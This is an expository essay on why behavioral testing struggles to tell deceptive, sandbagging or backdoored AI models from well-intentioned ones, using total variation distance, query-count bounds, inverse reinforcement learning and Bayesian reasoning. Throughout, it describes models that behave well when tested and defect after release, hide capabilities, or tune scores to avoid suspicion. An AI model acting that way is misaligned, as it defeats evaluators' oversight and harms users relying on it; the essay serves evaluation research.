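# Indistinguishability arguments and the limits of behavioral evidence about model intentions

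## What it means for two models to be indistinguishable

Developers and regulators judge AI models mostly by their behavior. A tester gives a model a few thousand questions or tasks, reads the responses, and decides whether the model is fit for release. An indistinguishability argument identifies a limit on what anyone can learn this way. If two rival hypotheses about a model predict the same responses, or nearly the same, the responses alone cannot settle which hypothesis is true. This reasoning is much older than its use on AI. Cryptographers use it to define secure ciphers, and statisticians use it to work out how much data they need to answer a question. In AI safety, the rival hypotheses concern a model's intentions.

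Two hypothetical language models review computer code for security flaws. The well-intentioned one reports every flaw it finds, as its developers want. The other does the same during testing, because a good record gets it released, but after release it would leave certain flaws unreported. A tester receives one of the two models, chosen by a coin flip, and has to say which one it is.

The model that would let flaws through is a *deceptive model*, one that behaves well when tested because doing so serves a goal its developers would reject. *Sandbagging* means concealing a capability by underperforming on a test, as when a model that can plan a cyberattack does poorly on an exam about planning one. A *backdoor* is a deviation in behavior that someone plants in a model to appear only in response to a *trigger*, a particular input or condition. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection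 as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a sticker on it. The categories overlap, since a developer could use a backdoor to make a model sandbag by training it to fail a chemistry exam unless the prompt contains a password. This would work even if the model had no goal of its own.

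### What the tester may look at

With *black-box access*, the tester can only choose inputs and see outputs. *White-box access* adds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activations (the values it computes while producing an output). *Training access* lets the tester train the model further and watch how its behavior changes.

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI audits and lists the techniques each level of access allows. Black-box access is enough for test sets and hand-made attacks. Studying a model's inner mechanisms and running the strongest automated searches for bad inputs both require its weights and activations. The paper also describes grey-box access, where the tester sees some internals, such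 as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. It counts further training as part of white-box access. Further training is better kept separate when the question is about intentions, because a tester can retrain a model through a company's interface without seeing its weights, and reading a model and retraining it can reveal different things.

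Outside evaluators usually work near the bottom of this scale. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that companies often restrict evaluators to black-box access, sometimes with a view of the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and give them days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Indistinguishability arguments are strongest when evaluators have only black-box access, as they often do.

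### The best possible test

Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. Let P be the distribution of the well-intentioned model's answers and Q the distribution of the deceptive model's. The *total variation distance* (TV) between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, where an event can be any set of answers. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. Cryptographers call it statistical distance.

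Suppose the tester submits a program for review. The well-intentioned model approves it in 70% of runs, asks for more context in 20% and reports a flaw in 10%. The deceptive model does these in 75%, 20% and 5% of runs. The event "approves the program" has probability 0.70 under P and 0.75 under Q. No other event has a larger gap, so TV is 0.05.

Any test comes down to a set A of answers on which the tester will say "deceptive". When the model is deceptive, the tester is right with probability Q(A). When it is well-intentioned, the tester is right with probability 1 − P(A). Each case comes up half the time, so the tester's overall accuracy is

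½ Q(A) + ½ (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ (Q(A) − P(A)).

By definition, Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed TV. It equals TV when A contains exactly the answers that the deceptive model is more likely to give than the other model. The best possible test is therefore right with probability (1 + TV)/2. In the code example, the tester should say "deceptive" whenever the model approves the program, and will be right 52.5% of the time.

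The derivation holds for testers of any skill and computing power. If TV is close to zero, the two models are *statistically indistinguishable*, meaning that no test does much better than guessing, however much computing it uses. The derivation also applies to evidence other than answers. Pichler and colleagues use the same formula for a detector that examines a model's parameters or its training data for signs of a backdoor. The detector's error is at least ½ − TV/2, where TV is now the distance between the distributions of that evidence. A tester with more access can ignore the extra information, so more access never lowers TV. It may raise TV a great deal, since two models with identical answers can have quite different activations.

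### How evidence adds up over many queries

A single question is a poor test, so testers ask thousands. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves an upper bound on what m queries can reveal when each answer comes from a fresh session, independent of the others. The proof uses the fact that TV equals the probability that the two models disagree when they run side by side and share their random choices in whatever way makes their answers agree most often. They then agree on all m queries, producing identical transcripts, with probability (1 − TV)^m. The TV between whole transcripts is therefore at most 1 − (1 − TV)^m.

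If the total variation distance between two models' outputs is 0.01 per query, the joint distance over ten queries is at most 0.096, so the best test for telling them apart is right at most about 54.8% of the time. Over 300 queries the joint distance can reach 0.951 and the limit on accuracy is about 97.5%, so a small distance per query does not by itself make a deceptive model undetectable.

How close the tester gets to this ceiling depends on the form the difference takes. Suppose first that the deceptive model gives a glaringly bad answer 1% of the time and the well-intentioned model never does. A single bad answer then identifies the deceptive model, and the tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 300 queries. Now suppose that reviewers find a bug in 50% of the programs that a well-intentioned model writes, and in 51% of those from a model that adds a few bugs on purpose. TV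 is again 0.01, but each buggy program raises the odds of sabotage by only 2%, so the tester's task is like telling a fair coin from a very slightly biased one.

Over n flips of the coin, the expected number of heads differs by n/100 between the two hypotheses, and the standard deviation of the total is about √n/2. If the cutoff is halfway between the two expected totals, an error rate of 5% each way requires half the gap to be 1.645 standard deviations. This gives √n ≈ 164.5, so the test needs about 27,000 flips.

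| Queries | Best accuracy, glaring failure in 1% of answers | Best accuracy, coin at 50% or 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 54.0% |
| 300 | 97.5% | 56.9% |
| 27,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The number of samples needed for a fixed error rate grows as one over the squared Hellinger distance, a standard result that Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) restate in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*. This distance is 1 minus the sum, over all outcomes, of the square root of the product of the outcome's two probabilities. It is about 0.005 for the glaring failure and about 0.00005 for the coin, a hundredfold difference at the same TV. As a rule of thumb, a tester facing a given TV needs between 1/TV and 1/TV² queries. If a saboteur's deviations pass for ordinary mistakes, the number is close to 1/TV².

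Grey-box access can sharply reduce the number of queries needed to tell two models apart. If a tester can read the probabilities a model assigns to its next word, a single query is enough to distinguish a model that gives a word a probability of 0.50 from one that gives it 0.51. This access helps much less when the difference is spread over the course of a long text instead of confined to one word.

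The starting odds also matter. If a deceptive model would fail unmistakably in 1% of answers, 300 clean answers cut the odds that the model is deceptive to about a twentieth of what they were. A tester who began at 50% ends near 5%, while one who began at 90%, perhaps because of how the developer trained the model, is still at about 31%. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, show how the number of queries needed depends on which hypothesis starts out less likely. Suppose the failure rate is ε, the less likely hypothesis has starting probability α, and the target for overall error is α/10. If failing models are the rare ones, on the order of 1/ε queries are enough, because the tester can assume the model is clean unless it fails. If clean models are the rare ones, the number grows by a further factor of log(1/α), because a clean record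 has to outweigh a strong initial suspicion.

All of these figures overstate what a tester can do, because they assume exact knowledge of P and Q, which nobody testing a language model has. Pichler and colleagues rank four kinds of backdoor detector by how much information each one has. The detector with the most information has the distributions of both the clean data and the attacker's data, and it performs optimally. Without the attacker's distribution, if the data can take infinitely many values, every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor. This result concerns universal detectors, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detectors work in specific scenarios.

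Even a small uncertainty about bug rates can make the two models impossible to tell apart. If the tester estimates a bug rate of 50% for the well-intentioned model and 51% for the saboteur, each to within half a percentage point, then a true rate of 50.5% fits both, and no number of programs will separate them. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that below this level of uncertainty, a slight increase can multiply the number of samples needed, and a test designed for slightly too little uncertainty can fail completely as data accumulate.

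### Three situations that look the same to a tester

A tester who reports that "the models could not be told apart" may be describing any of three quite different states of affairs.

If two models behave the same on every possible input, including triggers, the ceiling above holds even for a black-box tester who chooses each question based on earlier answers, because no question can distinguish the models. Telling them apart is also less urgent, since a deceptive model that answers every possible question as a well-intentioned one would does no extra harm for now. The two may still differ internally, and their behavior may diverge after further training.

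More often the models are alike only on the inputs that the tester tried. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested in almost no snow and then sold to someone who lives where it snows constantly. If snow turns up in one test drive in a thousand, and the safe and unsafe versions drive identically without it, the total variation distance per test drive is at most 0.001. On the buyer's roads it could be close to 1. Srivastava also describes a language model that receives very little toxic language in testing and a great deal of it from certain users. Neither case involves any intention. The test inputs didn't match the conditions of use, and one remedy is to choose inputs that match them better.

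That remedy is harder to apply if the model can recognize a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no amount of extra sampling within a recognizable test setting can, in general, establish that such a model is aligned, and concludes that evaluators need access to its internals. The claim about sampling follows directly from the definition of TV, because a distance of zero in the test setting stays zero however often the tester samples. The conclusion about internals follows less directly, because the argument covers only tests that the model can recognize, and a tester might instead make tests that it cannot.

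The remaining possibility is that the models differ, perhaps drastically, on the very inputs under test, but that finding the difference would take an impossible amount of computation. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, illustrates this with a game in which Alice flips a coin and Bob guesses how it will land. If Bob must guess before the flip, he wins half the time. If he may guess while the coin is spinning, he still wins only half the time, even though its motion already fixes the outcome. Instruments that record the motion precisely do not help him if he cannot process the readings before the coin lands. If the instruments are connected to a fast enough computer, he may start to win more often, because he can now use the same information in time.

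Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* when no test that runs in feasible time can tell them apart noticeably better than guessing, even if they differ in principle. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that looks random. With a 128-bit seed and a 256-bit output, it can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and true randomness is at least 1 − 2^−128, practically the maximum. The obvious test, described in the University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 7* (2023), is to try every seed and see whether one produces the string, but at a billion billion seeds per second that would take about ten trillion years.

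*Computationally secure cryptography* (Wichs and Kiffer, 2017) gives precise meanings to "feasible" and "noticeably". A test is feasible if its running time grows at most polynomially in a security parameter n, such as the length of a secret key. Its advantage over guessing is too small to be noticeable if it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c. The paper extends the definition to interactive games, in which the tester sends messages and reads replies, the version closest to questioning a model. Everyday encryption depends on this computational form of indistinguishability. When a key is even one bit shorter than the message, the encryptions of some two messages are at a statistical distance of at least one half, and the message is protected by the amount of computation needed to exploit that distance.

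Computational indistinguishability depends on unproven assumptions that statistical indistinguishability does not need. General-purpose pseudorandom generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Proving that one-way functions exist would also settle the central open question of complexity theory, by showing that P differs from NP. Cryptographers trust these assumptions after decades of failed attacks, and have used them to build backdoors that no feasible black-box test will find.

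### How much harm a small difference allows

When a tester cannot tell two models apart, it sometimes hardly matters which one goes into use, and the side-by-side comparison shows when. Let H be the greatest harm that any single conversation can do, and suppose that the harm depends only on what the user asks and what the model answers. If the two models run side by side on conversations from actual use, again sharing their random choices so that they agree as often as possible, they disagree with probability TV. They do the same harm when they give the same answer, and otherwise the harm differs by at most H. The expected harm per conversation therefore differs by at most TV × H.

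The TV distance in this bound is the distance in actual use. It can't be inferred from a distance measured on test inputs unless those inputs resemble the ones in actual use, and in the example of the car in the snow they don't.

A similar guarantee holds in the computational case, even though TV may be large. If a feasible program could score the harm in a transcript, and the two models' average scores differed noticeably, that program would be a feasible test for telling them apart. Models that no feasible test can separate must therefore do nearly the same amount of feasibly measurable harm on the inputs in question. The guarantee does not cover a cryptographic backdoor, because whoever holds the key can send inputs that the tester could never have found.

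Even where the bound applies, it can allow serious harm. Suppose the two models are within a total variation distance of one in a million in actual use, and people hold a billion conversations with whichever one the company releases. The deceptive model may then depart from what the well-intentioned one would have done in up to about 1,000 conversations. That matters little if the worst it can do in a conversation is give a rude reply, but even one such conversation may be too many if it can slip a flaw into the software that runs a power grid. If the worst harm is $10 billion, the bound allows an average harm of up to $10,000 per conversation.

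Ordinary testing would also have given little warning. After 10,000 independent queries at that distance, the best possible test is right at most 50.5% of the time. Even if every deviation were obvious, the tester would need about three million queries for a 95% chance of seeing one. TV is also an average over conversations and doesn't limit where the deviations fall. If a model deviated at random, most of its thousand deviations would occur in conversations about things like recipes and homework, but a deceptive model with the same TV could save them for the conversations where they do the most damage.

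## Why many different goals fit the same behavior

Suppose a tester knew a model's response to every possible input, in testing and in use. The tester would not need to sample inputs, and no trigger could stay hidden. But the tester might still not know the model's goals, because different goals can lead to the same behavior.

Garry Kasparov faced a human version of this problem in 1985, when he played 32 chess computers in one exhibition and began to get into trouble against a machine sold under his name. He recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that he feared people would say he had thrown the game to get publicity for the company if the machine won or even drew. He tricked it with a sacrifice and won. If he had lost, his moves would have fit both an honest mistake and a deliberate loss.

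### What a rational agent's choices reveal

The ambiguity is smaller if the agent never makes mistakes. Researchers study this case with a simplified agent that moves between states by choosing actions. A *reward function* assigns each state a number for how much the agent values being there, and a *policy* determines the agent's action in each state. A rational agent follows a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer the reward function from the policy.

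Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a given policy. In every state, the agent's action must lead to at least as much future reward as any alternative. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

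Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a gives the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and P_π gives them under the agent's own policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state, so the inequality compares the agent's choice with switching to a. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because an agent that values nothing has no reason to prefer one action over another.

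Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward only changes the units, so it doesn't affect behavior in any environment. Other ambiguity goes away with further experiments. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on the way. The experimenter can move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. If the agent then heads for y, it values y too.

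An experimenter who can build any environment can recover the whole reward function, apart from its units, unless the function is constant. The agent first chooses between pairs of states in a knockout tournament that finds its favorite and least favorite. It then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble on those two extremes, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of one part in a thousand, about 24 environments are enough.

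Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show similarly that if an agent chooses partly at random but favors better actions, its behavior in two sufficiently different environments can determine its reward up to a constant. But *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a case where no number of demonstrators is enough, because the environment contains variables they can't control. All these methods also require the agent to act on its real goals in every experiment. A deceptive agent could instead act on its developers' goals in any environment it believed was a test.

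Researchers often don't need to know the exact reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity within a group doesn't matter if every function in it leads to the same answer to the question at hand. Most kinds of data are sufficient for working out how to act optimally in the environment that produced them.

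This tolerance can disappear when the environment changes. Suppose that during training an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome fits the agent's choices exactly as well as a reward of 10 for A and −8 for B, since both average 1. If the action always leads to B after release, it is worth 1 under the first reward function and −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on an action's outcome. If the new environment responds differently to an action, then for any value, some reward function that fits the old data gives the action that value. So even unlimited data from a perfectly rational agent in one environment may do little to narrow down its goals in another.

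### When the agent may be irrational

People and language models make mistakes, so their behavior does not always serve their goals. To account for this, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill and bias. A pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner makes the pair explain π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

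Observing the agent in more environments no longer helps, because it only makes the policy longer, and the theorem covers policies of any length. Every planner p also has an opposite, −p, which maps any reward to the policy p would produce for the negative of that reward. So −p applied to −R produces the same policy as p applied to R. A rational agent that wants R therefore acts exactly like an anti-rational agent that wants −R and always picks the worst means to it.

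Consider a chess player who captures a pawn, walks into a trap and loses. At least five explanations fit the move.

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Win | Looks one move ahead and takes whatever is on offer |
| Lose | Does what the planner above would do for the opposite goal |
| Lose | Calculates perfectly |
| None | Takes the pawn whatever the goal is |
| Take that pawn | Grabs the largest immediate reward |

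Observing more games rules out some of these pairs. If the player usually wins, they can't both want to lose and calculate perfectly, though they may still have wanted to lose to this opponent. The pairs with an opposite goal or no goal at all can be extended to fit any number of games. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against inferring goals directly from results, since an agent can miss an achievable goal without wanting to. Likewise, a language model that fails a chemistry exam may not have wanted to fail.

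Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which goals an agent has. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running the planner on the reward function generates the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Several absurd pairs are almost that simple. In one, the agent values nothing and follows its policy anyway. In another, it gets a reward of 1 for whatever action its policy picks. Simplicity also can't separate a sensible pair from its opposite, because changing one into the other adds only two minus signs.

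The intended pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record how far each choice falls short of the best one. For example, a full account of a shopper would specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the shopper will pay for chocolate and, separately, for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair is longer, but state this as a conjecture. They prove the rest for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which operations like negation are short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the absurd pairs.

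The result is partly about labels. The shortest program that produces a strong player's moves may well contain a search for winning positions. The explanation in which the player has no goal still includes that search but labels it part of the "planner", so anyone reading the program would find it.

When two goals fit the same behavior, whether the choice between them matters depends on how they are used. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation will ever favor one theory over the other, but either can predict an orbit. Two accounts of a person's preferences may also predict the same behavior, yet an AI trying to satisfy those preferences would act very differently depending on which account it used. A commenter gives the example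 of a person who doesn't take heroin. The person may not want it, or may want it and be making a mistake by not taking it. A helpful AI would supply heroin only if it used the second account.

A tester who knows a model's entire policy will make the same predictions whichever goal they attribute to it, as long as the policy stays fixed. The attributed goal matters when the policy changes. For example, chess lessons should help a player who wants to win but blunders, while a player who was losing on purpose might keep losing. This assumes that the lessons improve the player's skill without changing the goal.

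Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they define what counts as a mistake, and conclude that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want. Algorithms can use them too. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers an agent's preferences together with its false beliefs and a particular kind of short-sightedness, then checks the results against human judgments. The choice of assumption matters. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), treating a systematically biased person as making only random errors led to very poor inferences, while assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was often good enough. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that an agent's steady improvement does not in general reveal its full preferences, because the improvement may show too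 little about how the agent ranks its worse options.

White-box access, the ability to inspect an agent's algorithm, can also help distinguish goals that fit the same behavior. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and matches a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that his hand is even better. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but the first involves a calculation about the cards and the second a calculation about Bob. An observer who could read her algorithm could tell which goal she had, provided that the part labeled "probability of winning" really computes that.

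### Whether there is a further fact to find

Some philosophers doubt that behavior always has a true goal behind it. Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that beliefs and desires are patterns in what an agent does. On this view, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. Descriptions of people's goals easily meet this test, since "she wants to win" predicts thousands of moves that would otherwise need separate explanations.

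Two different accounts of a person's beliefs can fit the same behavior. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently and bet on what she will do. Each is right most of the time and treats the misses as noise. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown wins that bet, Jones may have won as many of their other bets as Brown, and Dennett thinks there need not be a deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

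If Dennett is right, a tester who can't choose between two accounts of a model's goals may not be missing anything. But the tester still has to know whether the model will sabotage a power grid, and that question has an answer. Dennett accepts that a close enough look at the mechanism would predict Ella's act better than either interpretation, though with much more effort. So even on his view, there is still reason to read a model's internals to predict how it will behave in conditions nobody has observed yet.

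### A finite record and the next case

A real tester has only a finite record of a model's behavior, and hypotheses that fit that record may predict different behavior next. The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes this argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. A model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that moment fits both rules. Arvan concludes that no research could reveal which rule a model had learned until it was too late. He argues that studying its internals would not help, because researchers can examine the model in only a tiny fraction of possible situations. The 2026 date has passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one.

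Nelson Goodman set out the same structure in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain time, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The two descriptions imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that time, and the record alone does not favor either. It is also hard to dismiss "grue" as the more complicated word, because in a language where "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" were basic, defining "green" would require a date.

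Goodman's puzzle is a reason to suspect that Arvan's argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, nobody could know that bread will still nourish people next year or that an honest accountant will stay honest. Arvan recommends controlling AI as societies control people, through policing and social incentives, but any record that fits "responds to incentives" also fits "responds to incentives until a certain date". The argument establishes that no finite set of tests makes good behavior certain, but not that the two rules are equally likely. A decision to release a model depends on how likely each rule is.

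His claim about internals is also too strong. A model with fixed weights is a complete, finite object, and a program that waits for a particular moment to start lying differs from one that doesn't. Finding the difference may take more computation than anyone has, but that is a separate claim that needs its own proof.

Arvan's example is still more worrying than Goodman's. A model whose goals conflict with its developers' has a reason to behave well until it has power, so the hypothesis doesn't need an arbitrary date, as the hypothesis that emeralds will turn blue at midnight does. How seriously to take Arvan's hypothesis depends on how often training produces such models.

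### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change a tester's mind. Let d be the probability, before the test, that the model is deceptive. If a deceptive model passes with probability q and a well-intentioned one with probability h, the probability of deception after a pass is

dq / (dq + (1 − d)h).

Suppose that d, the prior probability that a model is deceptive, is 10%, and that well-intentioned models always pass the test. If deceptive models always pass too, the probability after a pass is still 10%, however long and expensive the test was. If a deceptive model would fail half the time, a pass lowers the probability to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. Passing five independent tests of that quality would lower it to about 0.35%.

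Tests of the same model are rarely independent in this way. Suppose the initial 10% probability of deception consists of 8 percentage points for deceptive models that would fail each test half the time and 2 points for deceptive models that would never fail. Passing more tests can bring the probability of the first kind close to zero, but it can't rule out the second kind, so the probability of deception never falls below about 2.2%.

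The rule also requires an estimate of h, and testers often don't have one. Buck Shlegeris makes this point in Redwood Research's *There are two fundamentally different constraints on schemers*, where "schemers" are deceptive models. An attempt to seize power is strong evidence of scheming, because a well-intentioned model would almost never make one. One security flaw in every 3,000 lines of code means little unless testers know how often a well-intentioned model would introduce such flaws.

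### Evidence from training

The model's training is one basis for choosing a starting figure such as the 10%. Shlegeris distinguishes between what people conclude from a model's behavior and what training does to the model directly. Suppose a deceptive model wants to do poor work on safety research, and its developers train it on many research tasks with reliable scoring. Each deliberately poor answer gets a low score, and training pushes the model toward the better answer it withheld. This can weaken the deceptive tendency even if nobody suspects the poor answers were deliberate. A developer who has trained a model this way has some reason to start below 10%.

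If a deceptive model gives the same answers as a well-intentioned one throughout training, training puts no pressure on it to change, and a high training score is no reason to start with a lower probability that the model is deceptive. A model might also keep its performance poor by never trying the better answer, which leaves training nothing to reinforce. A single observed escape attempt may be far too little data to train the tendency away, but it is enough to decide against releasing the model.

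Knowledge of training also affects how a tester should interpret an absence of misbehavior. Suppose a developer tests a series of increasingly large models for the abilities that deception would require, such as manipulating the people who grade their answers. The scores rise with size but drop for the largest model. That model may be worse at manipulation, or it may be good enough to hide its ability. The drop is suspicious because larger models are usually more capable. If a well-intentioned model of that size would score low 10% of the time and a deceptive one 80% of the time, a low score raises a 10% probability of deception to about 47%.

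Not every possible result can be evidence of deception. With the same numbers, a high score lowers the probability of deception to about 2.4%, and the probabilities after the two possible results, weighted by how likely each result is, average to the original 10%. A clean record can also make deception less likely overall while making skilled deception more likely. Suppose a tester assigns 80% to a well-intentioned model, 15% to a clumsy deceiver that the test would certainly catch, and 5% to a skilled deceiver that it would certainly miss. After a clean result, the probability of deception falls from 20% to 5.9%, but the probability of skilled deception rises from 5% to 5.9%, because the clumsy deceiver has been ruled out.

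Models of intermediate size can help separate the two readings of the drop. If the ability to deceive grows gradually, some models should be barely able to attempt deception and not skilled enough to hide it. Finding no such failures across a series of models is therefore more reassuring than finding none in the largest model alone. However, a capable deceiver that expected this comparison could aim for a score that levels off instead of dropping.

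## Rare failures and the number of test queries

A regulator may not need to know a model's goals, and may settle for an estimate of how much harm the model will do in use. Srivastava proves that a tester with black-box access can fail to estimate even this harm if the model misbehaves on a trigger that is rare in testing and common in use.

Suppose a coding assistant writes sound code but inserts a security flaw whenever a request mentions a certain payment library. One test request in a million mentions the library, but half the requests from a bank that has built its systems on it do. Srivastava calls the trigger's share of test inputs ε (here 0.000001) and its share of inputs in use δ (here 0.5). Each answer has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as possible), and L is the extra loss when the trigger appears. A model's *risk* is its average loss per query in use. If a flaw counts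 as a loss of 1 and sound code as 0, the assistant's risk at the bank is 0.5.

### What random tests leave open

The proof compares this assistant with a safe one that gives the same answers except that it handles the payment library properly. The two assistants' risks differ by δL. The tester receives one of them, chosen by a coin flip, and has to estimate its risk from m randomly drawn test requests.

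The two models can differ on a single test only if the trigger appears, so the total variation distance between their outputs is at most ε. By the rule for repeated queries, this distance is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m over m independent tests. Even the best method of telling the models apart is therefore wrong with probability at least ½(1 − ε)^m.

Any estimate of the risk also yields a verdict on which model the tester has. If the estimate is above the midpoint between the two possible risks, the verdict is "unsafe", and otherwise it is "safe". Whenever the verdict is wrong, the estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint, so it misses the true risk by at least half the gap, δL/2. Multiplying this error by its probability gives

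(δL/2) × ½(1 − ε)^m = (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

This is the smallest possible expected error, averaged over the coin flip. The expected error on at least one of the two models must be at least this large, so no estimation method can guarantee a smaller one. Statisticians call this argument the two-point method.

For 100,000 tests of the coding assistant, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905, so the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. An error of that size is large when the true risk is either 0 or 0.5.

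The best achievable error is larger still. The safe model always produces a clean record, and the unsafe one does so with probability q = (1 − ε)^m. If the tester reports a risk of x after a clean record, the expected error is x for the safe model and q(δL − x) for the unsafe one. The larger of these errors is smallest when the two are equal, at x = δLq/(1 + q), or about 0.24. After 100,000 clean tests, the report that minimizes the larger error is therefore 0.24, which is too high for the safe model and too low for the unsafe one. The clean tests would also lower a 10% suspicion that the model was unsafe only to 9.1%.

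The test inputs don't match the conditions of use, as with the car tested in almost no snow. A tester who drew requests from the bank's own traffic would find the flaw almost at once.

Srivastava does not establish matching upper bounds, which would show that some method of estimation does about as well as the lower bound allows. More tests may not always reduce the error. In the two-model problem, finding a single flaw is enough to determine the risk, because the tester knows in advance that the risk is either 0 or 0.5. A real tester who finds the flaw learns that it exists and how bad it is, but still doesn't know how often customers will mention the library. More random tests of the same kind can't reveal that frequency, so the error may stay large even after the lower bound has fallen close to zero.

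### How long a tester waits for a rare failure

If each test has an independent chance ε of containing the trigger, the average wait for the first one is 1/ε tests. The chance of missing it in all m tests is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). Running ln(1/η)/ε tests therefore reduces that chance to at most η. For a trigger that appears in one test in a thousand, Srivastava gives an average wait of 1,000 tests, with about 3,000 needed for a 95% chance of seeing it and about 4,600 for 99%.

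| Trigger's share of tests | Average wait | Tests for a 95% chance | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 300 | 461 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

If each test is an agent task that takes an hour, three million tests would take about 340 years of running time, although a tester can run many at once.

The formula also implies that after m tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/m. For 100,000 tests, that is three in 100,000. This bound applies only to inputs like the test inputs.

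All these counts are for a tester who recognizes the failure as soon as the trigger appears. Srivastava also considers triggers that change the model's answers only slightly. If the total variation distance between the safe and unsafe answers to a triggered input is at most c, the distance per test is at most cε. If the assistant inserts its flaw in only one triggered answer out of ten, c is 0.1 and the tester needs ten times as many tests, and even more if the flaws look like ordinary bugs.

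### Testers who choose their own questions

Skilled testers don't draw their questions at random. They follow up odd answers and try inputs that they expect to cause trouble. Srivastava proves a separate bound for such adaptive testers, who may choose each query in light of all the earlier answers:

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

The proof assigns every possible input a random number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε become triggers. The numbers are independent across any m inputs, so clean answers to earlier queries don't help the tester find a trigger. However the tester chooses the queries, each has probability ε of hitting a trigger, so m queries hit at least one with probability at most mε. If they all miss, the safe and unsafe models give identical answers, and the midpoint argument applies as before.

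With the coding assistant's numbers, this bound is about 0.0000002, roughly half a million times smaller than the 0.11 for random tests. It is so small because a randomly scattered trigger is also rare in use. Whatever customers ask, their requests contain it with probability ε on average over the random placement, so the gap between the two models' risks is εL. A tester who asked no questions and reported no extra risk would be off by εL/2 on average. The theorem therefore shows that clever questioning can't find a randomly placed trigger much faster than random guessing, but in a case where the harm at stake is tiny.

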